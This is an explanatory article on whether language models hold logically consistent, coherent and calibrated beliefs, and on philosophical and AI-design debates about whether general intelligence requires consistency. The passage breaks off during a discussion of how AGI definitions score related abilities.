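# Logical consistency of beliefs and general intelligence in machines: whether it matters and how it is measured

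## What consistency, coherence, calibration and general intelligence mean

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. People tend to expect this of an intelligent being, but they often contradict themselves, and so do the most capable language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Suppose someone asks one of these models how likely it is to rain in Oslo tomorrow, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and it answers 0.6. In a new chat, the same person asks how likely it is *not* to rain there tomorrow, and the model answers 0.6 again. It will either rain or not, so the two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

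The Oslo case is invented, but real examples are easy to find. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models related questions about future events, asking each question in a separate chat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat wins.

Researchers call a model "inconsistent" for several different faults. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. At least five properties are called consistency, and a system can have one of them but lack another.

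### Five properties that people call consistency

A set of flat assertions is *consistent*, in the strict sense, if all of them could be true together. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example of inconsistency from an older model, LLaMa-2 70b, which answered "true" both when researchers asked whether an albatross is an organism and when they asked whether an albatross is not an organism. A set of answers can also be inconsistent even when any two of them could be true together. For example, a model might hold that it will rain tomorrow, that the match is off if it rains, and that the match is on.

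Strictly speaking, the Oslo model has not contradicted itself in this way, because it has asserted neither that it will rain nor that it will stay dry. If it had to answer yes or no to each, and answered yes whenever its probability was above 50%, it would answer yes to both and contradict itself.

*Coherence* is the counterpart of consistency for probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution yields all of them. Such a distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes, and the probability of any event is the sum of the shares of the outcomes in which it happens. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain tomorrow and 0.6 for no rain are therefore incoherent, because the two must sum to 1. A model can have incoherent probabilities even when its yes-or-no answers are consistent. If it gives 0.9 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, it would consistently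 answer that it will rain and that it won't stay dry, but its probabilities still sum to 1.2.

Coherence also asks for more than pairs that add up to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 60% to the claim that Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to the claim that it will control at least 75%. Every outcome that makes the 75% claim true makes the 70% claim true as well, so the 75% claim cannot be the likelier of the two. (Someone who bets against incoherent numbers can lock in a profit, and many tests use the size of that profit as their measure.)

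*Stability under rewording* means giving the same answer to questions that mean the same thing but use different words. The Oslo model would be stable but still incoherent if it gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to a dry day however each question was phrased. A different model might give 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain when asked "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?", then 0.7 and 0.3 when asked "Will Oslo get rain tomorrow?" Each pair is coherent, but the four numbers together are not, because both wordings describe the same event. Filbry and colleagues therefore count instability as a kind of incoherence. They found many cases of it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and 10% to a death toll that reaches "four figures".

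A model can also be right most of the time but inconsistent when questions are reworded, which is the main finding of *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026). The study rewrote logic questions from templates and checked whether the answers stayed consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 86% for consistency on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but only 50% on stacked negations such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Ordinary users seldom write like that, so the 50% probably reflects how the model handles negation more than how it handles everyday rewording.

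*Repeatability* means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and a dry day 0.6 a hundred times in a row is perfectly repeatable, but it is incoherent because the two probabilities should add up to 1. If it instead gives 0.6 and 0.4 in the morning, then 0.7 and 0.3 in the afternoon with no new information, its answers are coherent each time but not repeatable.

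How consistent a model appears depends on what counts as the same answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats on its least random setting. But the study compared texts, and two texts can differ in wording and agree in substance. In the economics-exam experiment *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model received the same prompt twice and reached the same correct answer both times, by derivations that differed throughout.

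Poor repeatability can also look like incoherence. Suppose a model's probability for rain varies between 0.5 and 0.7 each time it is asked, and its probability for a dry day varies between 0.3 and 0.5. The averages may add up to exactly 1, but a single pair of answers rarely will. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small, so their count includes both random variation and persistent incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure the size of the incoherence in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, and they also ran a version of their test that averaged several answers to each question before checking whether the averages were coherent.

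The last of the five properties is *sensible revision* of beliefs over time. The usual standard comes from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strong beliefs should be and how evidence should change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the rule as a procedure, and Oslo will do to illustrate it. Say a model gives rain 0.6, and also holds that the barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. That makes four possibilities:

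| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| No rain | 0.12 | 0.28 |

When the barometer falls, the rule is to set the right-hand column to zero and scale up the remaining entries by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The 0.48 and 0.12 become 0.8 and 0.2, so the model should now give rain a probability of 0.8. If it instead moves to 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, its beliefs are coherent both before and after the news, but it has revised them in the wrong direction.

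The table used only the model's own numbers, so we can check how the model revises its beliefs without knowing whether the barometer is reliable. Filbry and colleagues did something similar with the game Twenty Questions. They took a model's own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer, calculated what the model should believe after several answers, and compared that with what it reported. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) makes the same distinction and examines whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another over time, rather than whether they are correct.

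### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A *credence* is the strength of a belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Calling the Oslo model's 0.6 a credence assumes that the number reflects a belief. Andrews and Sarkar avoid that assumption by saying that they test the coherence of responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

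*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 70% turn out true. Unlike the five properties above, calibration can only be checked against a record of what happened. If it rains on four days in ten, a forecaster who gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to a dry day every day is coherent but badly calibrated. One who always gives 0.4 and 0.6 is well calibrated, but these forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella because they are the same every day.

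The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 for rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Brier devised it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which makes his original numbers twice as large. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on that doubled scale. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

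### How one asks a language model for a belief

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this choice as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that running calculations in parallel on graphics chips can still produce different results from identical inputs. To find a model's belief about rain, one can ask it to write down a probability, or ask "Will it rain?" and read the probability it computes for "Yes" as the next token. One can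 also show the model its own answer, ask it to judge that answer, and read the probability of the token "True", as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, or offer the model a bet and see whether it accepts. The method used to get an answer or probability from a model is called *elicitation*.

These routes need not agree. A model could write 0.6 for rain, compute 0.8 for "Yes", and turn down a bet on rain at even odds. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities on a hard multiple-choice test, where they got only 16% to 29% of the questions right. Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five fairly small open models had already given and changed only the text before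 them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A token probability partly measures how natural the wording is in its context, which is different from how likely the answer is to be correct.

Measured consistency also depends on whether the questions are asked in the same chat. When they were asked in separate chats, Filbry and colleagues found violations in more than half of their scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When a model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. Filbry and colleagues suggest, roughly, that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no record of their answers from other chats to apply them to. A sceptic could reply that subtracting a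 visible 0.6 from 1 is arithmetic, and shows little about what the model would have answered without seeing the 0.6.

Models may still have beliefs to elicit despite these disagreements. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about the same cases in sixteen ways, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to predict some of the responses from the others by inferring a single degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones.

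### Two meanings of general intelligence

"General intelligence" has no more settled a meaning than "consistency". It often means competence across a range of tasks about as wide as a human's. This definition doesn't specify how a machine achieves that competence, so a system that could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist would qualify even if it assigned a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, provided such inconsistencies did not spoil the work. Whether they would is an empirical question. Some kind of consistency may be necessary for broad competence, for example if no system can plan a long experiment while contradicting itself about the first step. Or consistency may merely tend to rise with competence, as a sign of it and not a requirement.

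Other people use "general intelligence" to mean that a system has something like one picture of the world, draws on it in what it says and does, and changes it when evidence comes in. Some consistency among beliefs is almost part of this definition. One philosophical view goes further and makes some consistency a condition of having beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder use Goldstein and Lederman's criterion that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". By this criterion, a machine that contradicted itself badly enough would have no beliefs, rather than inconsistent ones. How much contradiction is too much depends on what counts as "sufficiently", and the standard must be lower than perfect rationality, because humans fall short of that too and nobody concludes that they believe nothing.

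Whether consistency matters for general intelligence depends on whether general intelligence means breadth or organisation. If it means breadth, a contradiction is one flaw in the machine's performance, and a good enough record elsewhere can outweigh it. If it means organisation, persistently giving incompatible answers about a claim and its negation counts directly against the machine, however good its record, while small changes in a numerical answer when a question is repeated hardly count. Consistency is not enough under either meaning. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

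## Philosophical arguments over whether a thinker must be consistent

Philosophers argued about whether a thinker can contradict itself long before anyone could test a language model, and nearly all of them had humans in mind. Some held that a creature whose apparent beliefs are badly inconsistent has no beliefs at all, which is the view behind Goldstein and Lederman's criterion. Others described careful people who seem right to hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

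### Whether a contradiction commits a thinker to everything

One argument for strict consistency comes from classical logic, the kind that most courses teach, in which every claim follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this *explosion*. Suppose someone accepts both that an albatross is an organism and that an albatross is not an organism. If an albatross is an organism, then either an albatross is an organism or Oslo is in Peru, because an "either-or" claim needs only one true half. But an albatross is not an organism, so the other half must be true, and Oslo is in Peru. The same steps would prove any other claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces this derivation to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, though explosion became the standard view only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

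Drawing a conclusion about thinkers from this requires two premises, that classical logic is right about what follows from what and that a thinker believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If both are true, a thinker with a single contradiction among its beliefs believes every claim and its negation, and such beliefs could not guide it in anything.

The premise about thinkers is false of people. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) calls a reasoner "incomplete" if she accepts some claims but fails to accept something that follows from them. A reasoner who contradicts herself will accept everything only if she is complete. In Parikh's example, people who say that all men are equal, but deny that Hitler was the equal of Gandhi, will still not agree that pigs fly. No human could be complete, because a complete reasoner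 who accepted the usual axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that mathematicians have yet to prove.

Other philosophers reject the premise about classical logic. A logic is *paraconsistent* if a contradiction in it does not entail everything. One of many such logics is Graham Priest's LP, which gives each sentence one of three values: true, false, or both. An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is true or both whenever every premise is. Suppose "an albatross is an organism" is both and "Oslo is in Peru" is false. Then "an albatross is not an organism" is both, and so is "either an albatross is an organism or Oslo is in Peru". Inferring "Oslo is in Peru" from those two sentences is invalid, because each premise has the value both and the conclusion is false, so the contradiction does not entail that Oslo is in Peru.

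LP also invalidates the inference from "it will rain" and "if it rains, the match is off" to "the match is off", and a reasoner who could not rely on that inference would have trouble making even simple plans. Diderik Batens's adaptive logics reject fewer classical inferences. A reasoner who follows one uses the classical rules by default, and withdraws a conclusion only if the claims behind it turn out to be contradictory.

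The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason for wanting a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Large databases often contain contradictions, because clerks make mistakes and sources disagree, and no general procedure is guaranteed to find them all. A program that applied classical logic to such a database could give any answer to any query. Scientists have worked with inconsistent theories too. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without giving off energy, but the model also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must give off energy. Physicists got useful results from the model without inferring arbitrary claims about electrons.

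None of this requires accepting dialetheism, the separate and more controversial view that some contradictions are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* makes a related distinction between an inconsistent theory, which may be worth repairing, and an absurd one. On the ordinary view, an inconsistent set of beliefs still contains at least one falsehood. But the explosion argument depends on inconsistency leading to something much worse than one falsehood, which happens only to a thinker that never stops deducing and never revises its beliefs.

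### Whether contradictory beliefs count as beliefs

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett started from a different place, the way we work out what someone believes. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, illustrates it with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that his opponent wanted to keep the photograph, took smoke as a sign of fire, and knew that fire would destroy it. In its strict form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

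1. A creature has certain beliefs only if crediting it with them helps to explain and predict what it does.
2. Contradictory beliefs do not help with this. Someone who believes both that the house is on fire and that it is not might run or might stay.
3. So a creature whose supposed beliefs contradict one another does not really have those beliefs.

Davidson wrote that anyone who attributes beliefs must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in the creature's behaviour. He also doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a* at the same time. Dennett wrote that as we uncover apparent irrationality, "our grounds for ascribing any beliefs at all wanes".

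The second step is flawed because a contradiction spoils only the predictions that depend on it. Holmes's smoke bomb would have worked just as well if his opponent had held contradictory opinions about taxation. Cherniak accuses Davidson of moving from "a large degree" of consistency to perfect consistency, and points out that people often do speak and act in ways that are best explained by circular preferences. If belief required perfect consistency, no human would have beliefs. Beliefs would be useful fictions at best, and it would be hard to see why Holmes's method works.

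Cherniak argues that a believer must remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs, but not necessarily all of them. If a creature could hold any number of contradictions, we could not predict anything it did, because it might also hold the opposite of any belief we attributed to it and act on that. But if believers had to remove every contradiction, no one would count as a believer. Cherniak calls the requirement between these extremes *minimal consistency*. It is one part of what he calls minimal rationality, which also requires making some of the useful inferences from one's beliefs and not doing too many things that make no sense given those beliefs.

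Parikh discusses a dialogue by Plato in which someone meets this requirement. Socrates asks a slave boy how long the side of a square must be if it is to have twice the area of a square with side 2. The boy answers 4. But he can multiply, and he gives up his answer once he sees that a side of 4 gives an area of 16, not 8. He corrected his inconsistent beliefs when he noticed the conflict, and nobody would say he had no beliefs before then.

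Dennett had asked how to choose a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that it depends on the psychology of the creature in question. Suppose a man has just been thinking that the landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and that he is playing the trumpet. If he cannot conclude that the landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong. The same failure is much easier to excuse if the thought about the landlord has not come to mind. No one is at fault for missing a conclusion that would take a human longer than the remaining life of the universe to reach.

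A creature with a different memory would therefore face a different standard, and we could not use a list of inferences that humans find easy to decide what to demand of a machine. *The Universality of Logic* disputes this. It defends the view that some logical abilities belong to every rational creature, so a creature that found them too difficult would not be rational. Cherniak left that question open in 1981.

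### The lottery and the preface

The inconsistent thinkers discussed so far have made mistakes, even if forgivable ones, but two well-known paradoxes suggest that a person can have inconsistent beliefs without making any mistake.

Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Suppose that a person believes a claim whenever she gives it a probability above 0.99. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999, so she believes that it will lose, and she believes the same about every other ticket. She also believes that one of the tickets will win. Her 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true, but the probabilities behind them are coherent, since she gives each ticket one chance in a thousand of winning. A large enough lottery produces the same inconsistency for any threshold below certainty.

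David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, uses an everyday example. An author has checked every claim in her book, but she knows that books like hers nearly always contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. She is nearly certain of each claim, yet she should think the book probably contains an error. With 300 such claims, the probability of at least one error is just over 0.95. If she believes whatever is at least 95% likely, she believes each of the 300 claims and also that at least one of them is false, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

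She could become consistent by giving up some of her claims, but she doesn't know which ones. If she gave up all 300, she would lose about 297 truths to get rid of about three errors.

The first of three common replies is that high probability is not enough for belief. On this view, the ticket holder should believe only that ticket 1 will *very probably* lose. This is plausible for the lottery, where the only evidence that a ticket will lose is the odds. It is less plausible for the book, because the author has carefully researched every claim, and if that does not entitle her to believe a claim, it is hard to see what would.

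Kyburg replied by rejecting the rule that someone who believes several claims must also believe that they are all true. The author may then believe each claim without believing the whole book. This fits the probabilities, which are 99% for each claim but only 37% for the whole book. But arguments rely on this rule. Without it, a person could accept every premise of a long argument, see that the conclusion follows, and still be entitled to reject it. The problem is small for short arguments, because two claims that are each 99% likely are at least 98% likely to be true together.

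The third reply is to drop all-or-nothing belief and keep only credences. The lottery player's credences are coherent, so they raise no puzzle. But people still have to say yes or no, and the author still has to decide what to print, so the same puzzle arises for assertion. Coherence is also very demanding, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated.

Even if both paradoxes succeed, they excuse only inconsistencies that involve many beliefs. Suppose someone has coherent credences and believes only what she thinks is more than 99% likely. Each of her beliefs has less than a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that any given 100 of them include a falsehood is below 100%. An inconsistent set is certain to include a falsehood, so any inconsistency among her beliefs must involve more than 100 of them. The lottery paradox therefore does not excuse a model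 that says that an albatross is an organism and then that it is not.

### How many beliefs anyone could check

Cherniak's other argument against perfect consistency is that no thinker could achieve it. The simplest way to check a set of beliefs is with a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsehood for the simple claims that the beliefs are about. Take someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow, that the match is off if it rains, and that the match is on. These beliefs involve two simple claims, so the table has four rows:

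| It rains | The match is on | "It will rain" | "If it rains, the match is off" | "The match is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | true |
| yes | no | true | true | false |
| no | yes | false | true | true |
| no | no | false | true | false |

No row makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. Each additional simple claim doubles the number of rows, so ten claims need 1,024 rows and 140 need about 1.4 million trillion trillion trillion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Cherniak's 1986 conclusion that an extremely fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check a set of 140 independent beliefs. (The entry describes the items to be checked as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the enormous number is the number of rows.) To finish in that time, the computer would have to check about two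 trillion trillion rows a second. Cherniak had already argued in 1981 that limits of this kind would apply even to a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. A thinker does not need to compare unrelated beliefs, and there are much better methods than truth tables for many sets of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that these methods are not expected to remove the difficulty in the worst cases. A thinker can therefore often check the beliefs that matter for the task at hand, but cannot count on being able to check all its beliefs.

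Some philosophers reply that perfect consistency can still be the ideal. Just as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces, we might describe a perfect reasoner and judge real ones by how close they come. An adult who checks more of her beliefs than a child does would then be more rational than the child. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison has a weakness, because physicists later add friction and get a better theory, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

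Cherniak goes further and argues that a limited creature would be irrational even to try to be perfectly consistent, because it nearly always has something better to do. He thinks a reasoner should make every feasible inference that looks useful, but this is a standard for reasoning well, which is higher than the standard for having beliefs at all. Someone who forgets to draw an obvious conclusion has reasoned badly but still has beliefs.

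### Minds with separate bodies of belief

In 1982, David Lewis described three inconsistent beliefs he had once held: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He argued that his beliefs were divided into separate fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and different ones guided him in different situations, so he never brought all three beliefs together.

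Philosophers use the term *fragmentation* for the view that a person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments, which may contradict one another. Robert Stalnaker adopted it to solve a technical problem. He represented a person's beliefs as the set of possible situations they leave open. Inconsistent beliefs leave none open, so everyone who contradicts herself would be represented as believing the same thing. Giving each fragment its own set of open possibilities avoids this. Andy Egan later argued that fragmentation can even be useful, because a creature that automatically trusts its senses will pick up some false beliefs, and it is better off if they do not immediately affect everything else it thinks.

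Cherniak (1983) reached a similar view from the study of memory. People recall different parts of what they believe in different situations, and two beliefs can conflict for years if nothing brings them to mind together. He complains that philosophers had almost universally idealised memory in their theories, and cites W. V. Quine's influential model of the human belief system as an example.

In an approach to logic called preservationism, the *level* of a set of claims is the smallest number of consistent groups it can be divided into. A consistent set has level 1, and the pair "it will rain" and "it will not rain" has level 2. The lottery player's 1,001 beliefs also have level 2, because all of them except "ticket 1 will lose" could be true together, and that belief can form its own group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a method called Chunk and Permeate, which lets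 selected conclusions pass from one group to another. It fits the early calculus, where Leibniz treated very small quantities as different from zero at one stage of a calculation and as zero at another.

Fragmentation keeps errors from spreading among a thinker's beliefs, but it also keeps useful information from spreading. In an example from Cherniak, someone who lives below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and also believes that it is raining. If she never puts the two beliefs together, she will not flee.

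One can explain away almost any contradiction by dividing a mind into enough fragments, so calling a mind fragmented explains little unless we can say in advance when each fragment will be active. Lewis's story meets this requirement reasonably well if he used one fragment when walking and another when taking the train. If we call a language model fragmented because it contradicts itself mostly across separate chats, we likewise need to say in advance which chats will activate which fragment.

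### Whether inconsistency is bad in itself

In a series of papers from the mid-2000s, Niko Kolodny doubted that anyone has a reason to be coherent for its own sake. Philosophers in this debate use "coherence" to mean that beliefs and intentions fit together, which includes being consistent. Suppose a forecaster believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will stay dry. Her evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so she should drop at least one for lack of support. For Kolodny, her only error is believing something her evidence doesn't support. If she dropped a well-supported belief and kept the other, she would become consistent but move further from what her evidence supports.

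One objection to Kolodny is that we criticise people for contradicting themselves even when we know nothing about their evidence. Kolodny can answer that the contradiction is enough to show that they have gone wrong somewhere, just as we know that two clocks that disagree cannot both be right. We might check clocks against each other all the time without thinking their agreement valuable in itself, and clocks that agree may both be an hour slow.

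The preface paradox fits this view well. In it, an author has good evidence for every claim in her book, and also good evidence that the book contains a mistake. Each of her beliefs is supported, so Kolodny has no reason to tell her to give any of them up. Someone who thinks consistency matters for its own sake has to say she is doing something wrong and explain what she should do instead.

On Kolodny's view, a contradiction is evidence of a fault somewhere, and how much it matters depends on the fault. Cherniak gives consistency a larger role, because he holds that a creature that never corrected even the plainest contradictions would not have beliefs. The two views are compatible, since a little consistency could be necessary for having beliefs even if more of it had no value of its own. Both views concern what it takes to have beliefs, or to have good ones. Finding out whether a particular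 machine meets the standard requires presenting it with two conflicting claims and observing what it does.

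## What definitions of machine intelligence say about consistency

Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether an intelligent machine would have to be consistent. Most current definitions of machine intelligence don't address the question, because they are based only on what a machine can do and not on whether its beliefs are consistent with each other.

### Whether intelligent machines may contradict themselves

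In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was referring to theorems, some of them his own, which imply that no machine can answer every mathematical question and always be right. A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can guess, as people do, at questions an infallible machine would have to leave unanswered.

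Infallibility is a stronger demand than consistency. An infallible machine would be consistent, because all its claims would be true. But a machine can be consistent and wrong about nearly everything, like the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Turing's remark therefore lets an intelligent machine make mistakes, but leaves open whether it may contradict itself. (A recent theorem, the consistent reasoning paradox, ties the two questions more closely together.)

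The philosopher J. R. Lucas made consistency central in 1961, when he used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that human minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. In outline:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is the work of a machine that proves theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules.
2. Gödel showed how to write, for any such machine that can do basic arithmetic, a sentence that is true if and only if the machine cannot prove it. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.
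3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So she can establish something that the machine cannot, and she is not that machine.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and Hilary Putnam pointed out that the machine can prove this conditional too. To go further, she has to know that the machine is consistent, which means knowing that her own reasoning is. If the machine is inconsistent, the argument fails, because in classical logic it can then prove every sentence, including the one it supposedly could not prove.

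Lucas replied that human contradictions are slips, which people withdraw when they notice them. But a machine could withdraw its slips too, and a habit of correcting contradictions does not guarantee that none remain.

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, dismissed arguments of this kind as "foolishness". He thought they compared inconsistent humans with machines whose designers had chosen to make them consistent. Designers don't have to make that choice. His own design stored knowledge in "frames", outlines of familiar situations, such as a child's birthday party, with default assumptions that new information can replace.

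In an appendix, Minsky attacked the main alternative, which was to write common sense down as a list of true statements and have a program deduce what follows. One of his examples was nearness. If A is near B and B is near C, it seems to follow that A is near C. But a program that applied this rule without limit would deduce that everything is near everything else. If its list also included the statement that Oslo is far from Peru, the result would be a contradiction. People apply the rule once or twice and then stop, but the logical systems of the time had no way to express "stop after three uses unless there is a good excuse". Minsky also told of a famous mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who replied in all seriousness that he would not take that step.

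Minsky concluded that consistency is not "necessary or even desirable" in a developing intelligent system, and that what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts and learns from mistakes. His examples support the claim about handling conflicts better than the claim that consistency is undesirable. One of his main complaints was that adding a statement to a logical system can add conclusions but never remove any. Logicians have since built systems in which a new statement can remove earlier conclusions, including Batens's adaptive logics, so a program can now reason about which places are near each other without concluding that Oslo is near Peru and without giving up consistency.

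The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language, ran into this problem in practice. Its engineers at first tried to keep the whole collection consistent, then gave that up and divided it into contexts called microtheories, which must each be consistent but can contradict one another. For instance, Dracula can be a vampire in the context of the novel, while vampires don't exist in the context for biology. This resembles David Lewis's fragmented beliefs about the streets of Princeton, except that Cyc's engineers labelled the fragments, so they could say in advance which one a question should use.

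Pei Wang's reasoning program NARS, described in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, can hold conflicting beliefs even about a single statement. Each belief has two numbers, a frequency (the share of the evidence that supports it) and a confidence (which grows with the amount of evidence). NARS never has time to use all its experience, so it often assigns different numbers to the same statement depending on which part it uses.

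Suppose NARS has data on ten birds in a garden, nine of which flew, and ten in a zoo's penguin enclosure, one of which flew. It may then hold two beliefs that "birds fly", one with a frequency of 0.9 and the other 0.1. When NARS processes the two beliefs together, a revision rule pools their evidence. Ten of the twenty birds flew, so the frequency becomes 0.5, and the confidence rises because there is more evidence. Until then, both beliefs remain in memory, which Wang thinks is sometimes useful, for example when the program needs to concentrate on one kind of experience.

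Minsky, Lenat and Wang were making design decisions, which are weak evidence about what intelligence requires. No program built on frames, on Cyc or on NARS came close to a human range of abilities. Language models came much closer, and they learned mostly by predicting text, with no rule that forced their answers to be consistent. This gives some support to Minsky's position, at least against the view that consistency had to come first.

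### What the performance definitions score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known mathematical definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

score = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments get more weight. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, it gets about a thousandth of the weight.

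The formula has no term for consistency. A machine that assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain in Oslo and 0.6 to no rain loses points only in environments where its reward depends on those answers. AIXI, the ideal agent Hutter designed to maximise expected reward, does keep a single set of weights over all possible environments and updates them by Bayes' rule, so something like coherence is part of the ideal. But the formula counts only the reward an agent earns, so a machine that chose the same actions as AIXI by a different process would get the same score.

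François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because it can come from practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. In his ARC puzzles, which test this, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A rule that contradicts any of the examples is wrong, so the solver's hypothesis has to be consistent with the examples, but its other beliefs can contradict each other.

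"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do), as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains. Its levels compare a system's performance with percentiles of skilled adults. The paper defines general intelligence by what a system can do, not by the processes behind it, so consistency counts only if a task tests it.

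*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring scheme. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% is AGI: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, its newest model when the paper appeared in October 2025, scored 57%.

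None of the ten abilities is having consistent beliefs, and neither is any of the narrower abilities within them. These four come closest:

| Narrower ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Probability | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Avoiding invented facts | 4% | 0% | 0% |
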